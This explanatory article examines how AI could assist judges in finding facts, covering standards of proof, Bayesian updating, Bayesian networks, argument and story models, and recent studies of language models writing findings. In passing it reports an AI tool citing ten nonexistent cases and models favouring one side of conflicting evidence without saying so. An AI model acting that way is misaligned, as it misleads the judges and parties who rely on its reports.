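# Keeping judges in charge of the facts: human-centred design of AI for courts

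## What does it mean for a judge, or a machine, to find the facts?

Human-centred design of AI for courts is the idea that software may sort, summarise or weigh evidence, but a human judge should decide what happened. It relies on the distinction between fact-finding (also called fact determination), which establishes the events behind a dispute, and the application of law, which involves choosing the legal rule that governs them. Li Zheng's *人工智能与事实认定* ("Artificial Intelligence and Fact-Finding"; 栗, 2020) treats fact-finding as the basis for applying the law. Li also considers it easier for software to take on than applying the law, because working out what happened is an everyday activity that requires less specialist knowledge.

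Suppose Anna sent her friend Ben €3,000 in March and wants it back. Ben agrees that the money arrived but calls it a gift. Both accept that a borrower must repay and that someone who receives a gift need not. The judge has a bank record, a message in which Ben wrote that he would "sort it out by summer", and the testimony of Clara, who remembers the two of them discussing the money over dinner. Whether Ben promised to repay is a question of fact, and once the judge has answered it, the legal result follows easily. The law partly shapes the inquiry, since it makes the promise to repay important and Ben's reasons for needing the money mostly irrelevant, but the judge cannot learn from a statute what Ben meant by "sort it out".

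### How sure the judge must be

The judge will rarely be certain about Ben's promise. The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. In common-law countries, a civil claimant like Anna has to show that her version is more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Della Torre (2025), in *Taking the Evolution of the Standards of Proof for a Criminal Conviction*, explains the difference by which kind of mistake is considered worse in each setting. Raising the threshold lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but increases the risk of rejecting a true one. Criminal courts accept more wrongful acquittals to have fewer wrongful convictions. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. The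 threshold can't be certainty, because some doubt remains in every case and every defendant would go free.

Suppose a false conviction does ten times the harm of a false acquittal, which is one way to read Blackstone's ratio, and let *p* be the probability of guilt. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which means *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil rule. Courts seldom state the threshold as a number, though.

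One reason is that lawyers disagree about what the threshold measures. Della Torre describes a divide between those who see it as a degree of conviction in the judge's mind and those who see it as a degree of justification that the evidence supplies, regardless of who assesses it. A well-founded figure from a computer could at least be relevant to whether the evidence meets a standard of justification, but it cannot meet a standard of conviction by itself, because nobody has yet been convinced. 栗 encounters this problem. A programmer can set "inner conviction" at about 90% and have the computer compare its total with that mark, but a program that reaches 90% has only completed a calculation, and 栗 considers a judge's belief to be more than that.

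### From fixed values to free evaluation

A standard of proof does not settle how the judge should weigh each piece of evidence. European lawyers have answered that question in two ways. Under legal proof, the older continental system, the law fixed how much each kind of evidence counted. Under free evaluation of evidence, the judge instead weighs it by reason and conscience. Ambos (2023), in *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, stresses that free evaluation is a method of weighing evidence and should not be confused with a standard of proof, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", which sets when the evidence is enough.

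Legal proof grew out of Roman and church law and had taken shape by the thirteenth century. To impose death or serious bodily punishment, a court needed "full proof", which Damaška, in *Evaluation of Evidence*, defines as either two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or the defendant's confession. Fraher (1989) notes that a crime nobody saw was therefore the period's textbook hard case, even when the circumstances plainly pointed to one person. The Carolina, the Holy Roman Empire's criminal code of 1532, gave a confession full weight and a single witness half. To illustrate, if the same rule applied to the loan, Clara's memory of the dinner would count as half a proof and Anna would need a second witness.

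Free evaluation of evidence arrived with the French Revolution. An instruction of 1791 told French jurors to follow their own conviction. Prussia extended the principle to professional judges in 1846, but kept the old rules for cases where the defendant faced death or life imprisonment. Ambos traces the wording of today's German code to that Prussian law. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny had argued for the change in a memorandum. His main argument was that how a person comes to be persuaded of a fact depends on logic, experience of life and so many details of the particular case that no set of general rules can capture it. He thought judges were still bound by the unwritten laws of thought and experience. German appeal courts have since pushed judges towards a conviction that they can explain to others.

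Damaška spends much of his book distinguishing rules that force a finding from rules that block one. In his reconstruction, the old law never compelled a judge to impose a blood punishment based on a confession or the testimony of two witnesses if he found that evidence unreliable. It did often stop him from imposing one when he was convinced of guilt but lacked the witnesses or the confession, and courts then tended to fall back on milder penalties. The familiar story, in which judges once applied fixed values to evidence and were later freed to weigh it themselves, is therefore too simple. Damaška also argues that well-chosen blocking rules would be useful today and that growing scientific knowledge is likely to make them more common.

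There were also respectable reasons for fixed rules. Damaška links their origin partly to the Church's need to supervise its lower courts, and Ambos reports that lawyers long regarded them as the only effective protection against arbitrary judges. Supporters of court software hope for similar benefits. *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* (2018), an article on the problems of building judicial AI in China, repeats the official view that such systems should help make judicial standards uniform.

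The same article raises the concern that the software will bring back legal proof. Chinese law already ties judges more closely than free evaluation would. Its criminal procedure code requires that evidence be "reliable and sufficient" and spells out conditions for this, so a judge's personal conviction is never enough. A program, it argues, has no reason or conscience with which to correct a rule that fits a case badly. It works from the file and does not take part in the hearing, where the judge sees and questions the witness. It can weigh evidence only by the rules people have given it. If programmers copy those rules from the procedure code, the program will give evidence fixed values that no human judgement can adjust.

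The worry applies more to some kinds of software than to others. A program that refuses to recognise a loan without a written agreement would be a blocking rule in Damaška's sense. A program that instructs the judge to find for Anna when a score reaches a certain level would be a forcing rule, which by his account even medieval courts did not have. Software that learns from past cases gives "one witness" no fixed value, because the weight of Clara's testimony can depend on everything else in the file. But its method of weighing evidence is still fixed before Anna and Ben enter the courtroom, so that part of the worry remains.

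### Four depths of use

Most court software does simpler work than weighing Clara's testimony. 栗 distinguishes four levels of AI involvement in the work of courts, from shallowest to deepest. At the first, AI takes over clerical tasks, such as transcribing hearings, sorting cases by type and looking up statutes or similar judgments. At the second, it assists by reviewing contracts, helping to gather evidence or drafting parts of a judgment. At the third, it computes statistics over many past judgments and gives the judge a forecast, for instance how often people in Anna's position have won with a bank record and no written agreement. At the fourth, it takes part in the decision itself, as with scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which a Wisconsin court allowed in sentencing in 2016. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Robert Buckland, a British politician who has also sat as a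 part-time criminal judge, describes a step beyond these, the fully automated court with no human judge. He adds that nearly all current uses of AI in judicial decisions are aids to a human.

Depth is only a rough guide to influence over the facts. Buckland points out that even assigning a case to a particular judge, which looks administrative, can affect who wins. Drafting and summarising may matter more. If an assistant prepares a chronology of the dealings between Anna and Ben and leaves out the message about summer, the judge may never ask what Ben meant. Automated fact-finding means using software to extract, weigh or combine evidence and so produce or propose a finding of fact. It can therefore begin at the second depth, well short of replacing the judge.

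### What judges use now

The best figures on current practice come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving federal judges, and 112 responded. The survey listed twelve products, some made for lawyers and some general tools built on large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can read, summarise and write documents). More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one in their judicial work, 22.4% used one daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any. The legal products were more popular than the general ones, and the most popular was an AI research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw.

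Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) announced these results, and its title is fair if "adoption" includes having tried a tool once or twice. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had already reported using one of the listed tools, including three who used one weekly. They may have forgotten, or thought that this use didn't count.

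The answers about purpose bear more directly on fact-finding:

| Use of AI in the judge's own work | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The most common use therefore concerns the law rather than the facts, and the last line represents two people. Use by judges' staff follows a similar pattern but is slightly higher, with 39.8% of judges reporting that others in their chambers use AI for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues suspect that judges under-report staff use, since several admitted they did not know what their staff were doing. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written herself. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited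 did not exist.

These numbers are uncertain. Only 22.3% of the sample replied, and judges with strong views on AI may have been keener to answer, or more reluctant to admit what they do. The margin of sampling error is up to nine percentage points either way. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. Still, a random sample is much better than the volunteers who usually answer such surveys, and the finding that use was widespread but occasional in late 2025 would hold even if the errors were quite large.

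"Reviewing documents" also covers more than the phrase suggests. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Daniel Wu's article in the *Washington Post*, describes the practice of Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey. Rodriguez has a tool turn the filings into a timeline and suggest questions for the lawyers. In areas he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided. He also imagines an age discrimination case in which one side asks him to rule without a trial. He says he would upload everything and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. The tool would then be searching the evidence for the very thing the case is about. The judge still reads the result and decides, but if the tool misses a remark, he may now find it only by chance.

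### The argument in steps

Human-centred design aims to let judges use AI's help without handing over the decision. The argument for it has five steps, and the following sections test each one.

1. **Machines find facts in a limited way.** In the example that 栗 uses, software can learn that quarrels and killings tend to occur together, but it has no grasp of the anger that leads from one to the other.
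2. **Judging draws on human capacities that machines lack.** Buckland recalls King Solomon, who offered to cut a disputed child in two and recognised the mother as the woman who would rather give it up. Solomon had no rule for this. He relied on an understanding of people that he shared with both women.
3. **Whoever builds the tool shares in judicial power.** Developers choose what the software counts as important, and judges mostly cannot check the choice. *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* goes further and worries about engineers who could plant a back door or quietly change the rules.
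4. **So the tool should leave the decision with the judge.** The same article wants regulations to reserve the final word to judicial staff, much as Chinese health rules of 2017 reserve the final diagnosis to a qualified doctor when AI assists.
5. **Courts can do this without giving up the time saved.** Software would take the repetitive work and leave judges more time for the questions that need them.

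Of these steps, the claims about what machines cannot do are the most vulnerable to technical progress. 栗 was writing in 2020, before large language models reached the courts, and expected engineers to overcome the obstacles one by one. If that happens, the case for leaving the decision with the judge has to rest on the other two arguments, about the human side of judging and about who may exercise judicial power, and a more accurate machine does not obviously answer either. The promise to save time is a separate claim that could be tested by timing the work. It is also in tension with the fourth step, because every hour a judge spends going back over the evidence reduces the time saved by the software.

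## How can a computer turn evidence into a finding of fact?

To decide whether Ben promised to repay Anna, a computer needs the evidence in a form it can process, a way to combine the pieces, and a way to state the result. 栗 treats these as the three stages of automated fact-finding. In 2020 the obvious way to combine the evidence was to calculate with probabilities. This is still the easiest method to inspect, since anyone can redo the calculation. Researchers have also built systems around arguments and stories, and large language models now write findings without showing any calculation.

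### From a bloodstained knife to a conclusion

栗 explains the first stage with a bloodstained knife. A judge can consider the victim's blood, the fingerprints on the handle and the shape of the wound together. Nobody can list in advance everything the knife might show, because judges notice different things and other evidence can change its meaning. A computer cannot take in the knife as a whole, so people or software have to record its features separately.

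Image recognition helps only a little. Software learns to recognise faces by comparing vast numbers of them, but each piece of evidence belongs to a single case. Matching a photograph to a stored picture of a man also doesn't give the software any understanding of who he is. 栗 therefore suggests recording how much each item of evidence proves. For a knife, the fact-finder considers the blood, the fingerprints and the connection between them, and states as a percentage how far the knife supports guilt. Once a human has weighed every item this way, the computer combines the percentages. The work is divided like this because people judge single items fairly well but struggle to keep many in mind at once.

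Testimony is harder to convert. "I saw him holding a bloody knife" is about the murder weapon and helps the prosecution, though it doesn't say either. 栗 proposes that programmers collect many cases and turn each word into a long list of numbers, all zeros except for a single 1, so that the distances between lists show which words are related. But these lists are all equally far apart, so "knife" would be no closer to "blood" than to "Tuesday". Modern systems learn denser lists, in which words that people use in similar settings lie close together, and they can usually tell what such a sentence is about. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for language models in court work, includes a similar task. The model has to sort the evidence by describing each piece and explaining what the party wants to prove with it, but it doesn't have to weigh the evidence.

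For the second stage, 栗 proposes Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The program would apply it to one item of evidence at a time, starting each calculation from the previous result. At the third stage it would compare the final probability with the standard of proof and report a conclusion. 栗 expected the reporting to be difficult too, because a program naturally produces a number, while a court has to give reasons in words. If a strange word appeared in a program's finding, nobody could tell whether it was intended or the result of a malfunction. Since whole cases looked too complex, the article recommends training programs on small, separate problems, with little enough data for a person to survey.

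### Updating by odds

Bayes' theorem is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the prior probability, which is how likely the claim is before considering a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds express how likely the claim is after considering that evidence.

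Suppose that, before reading Ben's message, the judge thinks it equally likely that he did or did not promise to repay, so the prior odds are 1. Suppose also that 45 out of 100 people who had promised would write something like "I'll sort it out by summer", compared with 5 out of 100 people who had not. The likelihood ratio is 45 ÷ 5 = 9, so the posterior odds are 1 × 9 = 9. The probability that Ben promised is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9.

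That last conversion works only if the two claims exclude each other and cover every possibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) points out. "Ben promised" and "Ben did not promise" do both, but "it was a loan" and "it was a gift" leave out other possibilities, such as Anna paying Ben back for something.

栗 prints a simpler formula than this, but it is wrong because it multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior probability instead of the prior odds. For Ben's message it gives 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, a probability of 450%. It leaves out the normalising term, which is the overall probability of seeing the evidence whether or not the claim is true. Here that term is (0.45 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.25, so the correct probability is 0.45 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 0.9, as before. The short formula is nearly right for claims that start out very unlikely. With a prior of 0.1%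 and a ratio of 9, it gives 0.9%, and the correct answer is 0.89%. With the same ratio, it gives more than 100% for any prior above one in nine. The mistake does little harm to the article, whose argument doesn't depend on the arithmetic, but software that used the formula would soon produce impossible results.

### The starting value

栗 assumes that a neutral computer has to start at 50%, and objects that this departs from how judges work, since a judge's first impression comes from experience. The choice has large effects on the result as well. If the court sets its threshold at 0.9, Ben's message is just enough from a starting value of 0.5 and falls short from anything lower:

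| Starting probability | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 9 | Ratio needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.857 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.692 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 891 |

Two judges who agree completely about the message could therefore reach opposite findings because one began at 0.4. The arithmetic does not determine who should choose the starting value and the threshold, which is a question about judicial power.

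Starting at 50% is not neutral in a criminal case either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an expert who testifies that blood from the crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unrelated people would match by chance. If the prior probability that the blood is his is 1%, the match raises it to only about 17%. Concluding from the 5% figure alone that the blood is 95% likely to be his is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an unrelated person would match with the chance that a person who matches is unrelated. A computer that started at 50% would arrive at just over 95%, almost exactly the figure that the fallacy produces.

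Very strong evidence makes the starting value much less important. In a Minnesota paternity case from 1983, an expert's evidence implied that about one unrelated man in 1,121 would have the genes needed to be the child's father. With that evidence, a starting probability of 1% that the man is the father rises to 92%, and any starting value above about 0.8% gives at least 90%. A program can show the judge how the answer changes across plausible starting values, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. The judge would see that the choice of starting value hardly matters in the paternity case but decides the outcome in Anna's.

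Someone also has to supply the likelihood ratio. Population figures exist for blood types and genetic profiles, but the 45 and 5 for Ben's message are invented, because nobody keeps statistics on how borrowers write to their friends. A judge who had to provide such numbers would be guessing from experience.

A witness adds another layer of uncertainty. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* separates the credibility of a report from the relevance of the event it describes. Say Clara testifies that Ben mentioned "the loan" at dinner. Ben might be nine times as likely to use the word if he had promised to repay (90% against 10%). But Clara may have misheard. If she would report the word 80% of the time when Ben said it and 20% of the time when he didn't, her testimony is just under three times as likely if he had promised (74% against 26%).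 A program that treated her report as proof that Ben said the word would give her testimony about three times the weight it deserves.

### Two witnesses or one?

Clara's husband, David, now gives the same account. For simplicity, each statement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the judge starts at a probability of 0.5. If both heard Ben and remember the evening for themselves, the ratios multiply, so the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 and the probability 16 ÷ 17, or 0.94. If David went home early and is repeating what Clara told him, his statement adds nothing, so the odds stay at 4 and the probability is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, Anna wins only in the first case.

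The correct rule is to ask how much more likely each new item is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given the evidence already counted*. Once Clara's statement has been counted, a statement from David that only repeats hers is equally likely whether or not Ben promised, so its ratio is 1. David's written statement may look the same whether he is repeating Clara or knows independently, but a judge can find out by asking him how he knows.

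Courts have wrongly treated related pieces of evidence as independent even when no software was involved. Sally Clark, an English mother, was charged with murder after two of her baby sons died, in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. The multiplication is valid only if the deaths were unrelated, and the brothers may have shared a genetic or environmental risk. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court eventually overturned the verdict. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, witnesses described a couple whose features included a beard, a moustache, blonde hair and a ponytail. A mathematician multiplied the estimated frequencies of these and other features to get 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction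 in 1968, partly because the estimates had no reliable source and men with beards often have moustaches too.

### Bayesian networks

To allow for every possible dependence between facts, a program would need a probability for every combination of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is more probabilities than anyone could estimate for one case.

A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities needed. It is a diagram in which each item is a circle, and an arrow runs from one circle to another when the first directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Each circle has a table that gives its probability for each combination of states of the circles pointing to it. If no item has more than two arrows coming in, each table needs at most four numbers, so 20 items need at most 80.

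The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a small murder case with three circles. One stands for whether the suspect is the murderer, one for whether his blood type matches a stain, and one for whether an eyewitness reports seeing him nearby. Arrows run from the first circle to the other two. The prior probability of guilt is 1%. The blood is certain to match if he is guilty and matches 6.3% of the time if he is not. The witness reports seeing him 70% of the time if he is guilty and 40% if he is not. That makes five numbers in place of the eight combinations in a full table, and software can then answer any question about the case:

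| Evidence | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Blood matches, nothing known about the witness | 13.8% |
| Blood matches, witness did not see him | 7.4% |
| Blood matches, witness saw him | 21.9% |

Two pieces of incriminating evidence leave the probability of guilt at about 22%, which is lower than most people would guess.

The saving depends on an assumption called the Markov condition. Once the states of the circles that point directly to an item are known, nothing else in the diagram may change that item's probability, except the things the item itself influences. In the murder case, if we know whether the suspect is guilty, the blood result gives no further information about what the witness will say. Each time the modeller leaves out an arrow, they make a claim of this kind, and the program will still produce a result if the claim is false.

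A network can handle David's testimony if the modeller adds an arrow from Clara's statement to David's and another circle for whether David is copying her. Suppose Clara and David, speaking independently, would each give this account 80% of the time if Ben promised and 20% if he did not, and that there is an even chance that David is copying. The combined ratio is then 6, and the probability that Ben promised is 0.857. This is closer to the figure for pure copying (0.80) than to the figure for two independent witnesses (0.94), because copying makes the two accounts more likely to agree, especially when they are false. Few people would arrive at 0.857 by intuition, so the calculation can help a judge.

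The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built for Sally Clark's whole case. Unlike the paediatrician, they let the cause of the first death influence the cause of the second. Her probability of guilt started at about 8% and rose to 70% with the prosecution's evidence of bruising and no earlier illness. It fell below 0.5% when they added evidence, discovered later, that one son had been ill.

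A person still has to choose the circles, draw the arrows and fill in the tables, and the two sides in a trial may do this differently. *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* considers cases where prosecution and defence each have their own model, with different variables, and looks for a way to compare the two. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* analyses a real case in which the prosecution argued that a sound on a recording came from the suspect scraping blood off a wall. The defence offered only a denial at trial, but the modeller needs a figure for how likely the sound would be if nobody had scraped the wall, which depends on what else might have made it.

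In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, the mathematician Meester (2019) responded to two Bayesian analyses of a Dutch murder case, the Simonshaven case. He accepts that the method can prevent errors such as ignoring dependence, but he argues that analysing a full case this way is not feasible and that assigning numbers to the probabilities raises serious problems. His view leaves room for a program that checks one step of a judge's reasoning but does not produce the finding.

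### Arguments and stories

Other researchers try to model proof without starting from numbers. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* names arguments, scenarios and probabilities as the three main tools for modelling proof and tries to connect them.

Argument models go back to the charts that the American lawyer John Henry Wigmore drew for criminal cases. They record which statements support a claim and which attack it. Clara's testimony supports the claim that Ben promised. Ben objects that she had left the table by then. Anna replies with a restaurant bill showing that Clara paid at the end of the evening. A program can evaluate these arguments by applying a simple rule that an argument stands if every attack on it fails. Nothing attacks the bill, so it defeats Ben's objection and Clara's testimony stands. If Ben produced evidence that somebody else had used her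 card, his objection would stand and defeat her testimony.

People have to supply the arguments and objections, and decide which should win when two conflict and neither has an answer. They don't have to invent a percentage for the reliability of Clara's memory. But the program's result is only that the promise stands, so the judge cannot tell whether it barely stands or is beyond doubt, which is the difference between a civil and a criminal standard of proof.

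Zhu, Yang and Zhou (2015), in *CDMBE*, tried to bring degrees of credibility back into a model meant for continental legal systems. The user draws a map of the case with five types of relationship between items, and the program calculates how credible each assumption is from the credibility of the evidence and how strongly it supports the assumption. They report results in line with those of a Bayesian model, which shows that the rules are consistent with Bayesian ones but not that either model gets the facts right. The user also has to supply the numbers again.

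In a story-based model, the fact-finder compares whole accounts of what happened. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that judges and jurors build stories from the evidence and choose between them by how coherent and complete they are and how well they fit. Anna's story might be that Ben was behind on his rent and expected a bonus in June, which explains both the transfer and the word "summer". In Ben's story, the money was a birthday present and "sort it out" referred to a holiday they were planning. A program could list which evidence each story explains and flag that Ben's does not explain the size of the present.

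People have to supply the stories and the common knowledge that makes them plausible, such as how much friends usually spend on presents. If neither side thinks of the true story, a program that only compares the stories it has will never find it. A modeller can also put a story inside a Bayesian network by adding a circle for the whole scenario, with arrows to each event in it, so that evidence for one event makes the others more likely. This reproduces the persuasive effect of a good story, which can help or mislead. For example, proof that Ben expected a bonus would raise the probability that he promised to repay, even if nobody heard him promise.

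### Reading the file and writing the finding

A large language model works differently from all of these. It writes text one small piece at a time, calculating at each step which piece is likely to come next, given its input and what it has written so far. To get a finding of fact, a user gives the model the claim and the evidence and asks what happened, and the model writes a paragraph like the ones judges write. The probabilities it calculates are for the next piece of text, not for whether Ben promised to repay, and there is no likelihood ratio for Clara's testimony that a judge could look up and dispute. If the user asks how sure the model is, it produces that answer in the same way.

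Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, tested how well this works on 657 Chinese civil judgments. From each judgment they extracted the plaintiff's claims, the list of evidence, the judge's findings of fact and the outcome. They then gave a model only the claims and the evidence, and it had to write the facts. In one example, a landlord and a restaurant tenant disagreed about when the tenant had moved out. The tenant's application to close and some chat messages pointed to 31 May, but the landlord's evidence showed the tenant still there on 7 July. The judge sided with the landlord and found that the tenant owed rent for June. To write findings like this, the model has to settle contradictions in the evidence that a summary could leave open.

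The researchers scored the written facts indirectly, by giving them to a model with the claims and the evidence and checking whether it correctly predicted that the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models, was right for 52.6% of claims, compared with 50.8% without writing the facts first and 56.4% with the judge's own findings. A program that always answered "fully supported" would have scored 38.7%. Accuracy was low even with the judge's findings, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in predicting the law and the amounts, so the scores measure fact-finding less well than they seem to. Liu and colleagues also report that writing the facts first closed 38.5% of the gap between using the evidence alone and using the judge's findings, an average gain of 1.4 percentage points for the four general-purpose models.

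When a plaintiff should have lost but the defendant had submitted no evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on only 19.3% of claims, and GPT-4o on 29.8%. The models tended to decide for whoever had supplied the documents, whereas a court rejects a claim that the claimant has failed to prove, even if nobody contradicts it. The order of the evidence also affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It predicted total defeat for the plaintiff in 18.4% of cases when the defendant's evidence came last, close to the true figure of 17.2%, but in only 1.8% when the plaintiff's evidence came last. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models favour the party whose evidence comes last, but the other five models' predicted loss rates hardly changed, so the finding depends largely on one model.

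Two features of the test limit what it can show about courts. The evidence came from published judgments, so the models read short descriptions that a judge had written after deciding the case. The models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer research still treats the order of evidence as a source of error. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which covers public claims rather than court cases, asks a model for the same verdict five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and takes the majority answer.

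Contradictory evidence is also a continuing problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), also about fact-checking, finds that models too rarely use the option to report that the evidence conflicts. It cites earlier research in which models noticed many conflicts but often favoured one side without giving a reason. In Anna's case, if the evidence for and against a promise is evenly balanced, she loses, because she has to prove the promise. A model that picks the more appealing version can decide in her favour instead, and its written reasons may not mention the conflict.

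One response is to let language models read the evidence and leave the verdict to a fixed rule. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a procedure in which models play the roles in a hearing and one of them, the auditor, selects which findings to admit. The verdict is "supported" if all the admitted findings support the claim, "refuted" if they all contradict it, and "conflicting" if they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict. If the procedure cannot admit any verdict, it abstains. A reader can see which findings led to the result, much as in an argument map. But the hard part is now the auditor's choice of findings, and only two of the 958 verdicts the procedure issued were "conflicting".

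Language models need far less preparation than the other methods. Nobody has to draw arrows, list objections or estimate how often borrowers mention the summer. But someone has to decide what goes into the file, in what order and with how much detail, and has to tell the model which claim to examine, who must prove it and to what standard. These decisions can determine much of the finding. *JUSTICE* (2026), a system that writes complete Chinese judgments, starts from a description of the facts, and whoever wrote that description has already done much of the fact-finding. The instructions may also need to change during a hearing, because new evidence can change which legal rule applies and therefore which facts matter, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out. If a new message showed that Ben had offered to repaint Anna's flat in exchange for the €3,000, it would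 no longer be right to ask whether he promised to repay it, and someone would have to notice this and change the question given to the model.

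## Which parts of fact-finding can a machine still not do?

Judges have to notice when new evidence changes what a case is about, and many lawyers doubt that a machine could. Some of their arguments are about what computers could do in a particular year. Others are about information that never reaches the computer, however capable it is. The most ambitious argument is that finding facts takes something no program could have, such as reasons or beliefs.

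### What newer models have overtaken

栗's 2020 article is a convenient checklist because it details what computers could not do at the time. 栗 worried that objects and testimony were difficult to turn into data, and that programs could not improvise. An algorithm was like a cook who can follow a recipe but can't make a meal from whatever is in the kitchen. Programmers would have to plan ahead for a missing weapon, an unknown motive and every other gap.

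Most of that list is out of date. A large language model can take statements, contracts and messages as they are, and nobody has to plan in advance for a case where the weapon is missing. Cho-Ying Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, gave 20 models 500 invented American criminal cases and asked them to act as jurors. In one case, a woman killed her partner with a single stab wound during a fight and said he had been threatening her for weeks. One simulated juror chose manslaughter, on the ground that a single wound in a scuffle suggested a reckless killing rather than an intended one. 栗 had doubted that a machine could connect "blood" and "knife" with killing, but this model connected the number of wounds with the woman's state of mind.

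Judging evidence correctly is harder than handling it, and Wu's cases cannot test whether a model judges correctly because they have no correct answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked that they were arguable. On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for 64.5% of the decisions, and only three of the 500 cases produced a unanimous verdict. Part of this spread comes from the design, because each model played twelve jurors whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A split between murder and manslaughter also counts as disagreement, even though both are convictions.

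*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports tests of models on 300 public claims with known answers, each with a fixed set of evidence. A model acting as the judge reached a verdict on 203 claims, and 75% of those verdicts were right. The staged hearing with an auditor reached only 166 verdicts, of which 78% were right. The hearing made fewer mistakes mainly because it decided fewer claims, and it also reached fewer correct verdicts, about 129 against 152. The models included Gemma, a freely available family from Google, and the strongest current systems might do better.

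*ALARB* (2025), a set of tests on Arabic commercial cases, includes a task that requires no fact-finding. Models are given the facts and the court's own reasoning and only have to state the verdict. Fewer than half of the models were right more than 60% of the time. Part of the difficulty was reading dense legal Arabic, and part was probably arithmetic, since many verdicts include a sum of money. As with Liu and colleagues' test, low scores therefore do not show that models misjudge what happened.

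Omissions from a summary are also harder to catch than made-up citations. Courts increasingly receive filings that cite invented cases, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, and a clerk can catch these by looking them up. Only someone who reads the whole file will notice that a summary has left out a message or a remark.

### What never enters the file

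In October 2025 the law school of the University of North Carolina held a mock trial of a fictional 17-year-old student accused of robbery, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, from the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media, describes how a librarian transcribed the testimony and arguments in real time and passed the text to the models. The models did not receive the pauses or changes of tone that a human juror would have heard. Many newer models accept sound and images, so a court could supply some of this, but research on lying suggests that it would help little.

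Missing evidence is a bigger problem than missing tone. If nobody has asked Clara how well she could hear over the restaurant's music, the answer is not in the file and a program cannot work it out. A program can suggest such questions, as the tool Judge Rodriguez uses in Texas does, but a person still has to ask Clara, listen to her reply and decide whether it raises another question. Liu and colleagues also found that models handle cases badly when the defendant has submitted no evidence.

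Unusual facts cause a related difficulty, which 栗 explains by comparison with board games. Chess is already a mathematical object with complete rules, so a computer can try vast numbers of moves and calculate where each one leads. To turn a court case into a model, someone has to leave out details that seem irrelevant, and one of those details may decide the case. Language models don't need anyone to simplify the case first, but they have learned from what people usually do and mean. Suppose a message between Anna and Ben says "by summer", which is their running joke for "never". A model can take the joke into account if one of them mentions it. Otherwise it will settle on the ordinary reading, and so will a judge, unless she sees Anna smile when the lawyer reads the message aloud and asks Anna why.

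### Can a machine tell who is lying?

Judges traditionally hear witnesses in person partly to see whether they are honest, but experiments suggest that people are not much better than chance at telling. When half of the statements are lies, guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) puts human accuracy at about 54%, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that experience as a police officer does not significantly improve it. People also tend to believe what they hear, so they recognise true statements more often than lies.

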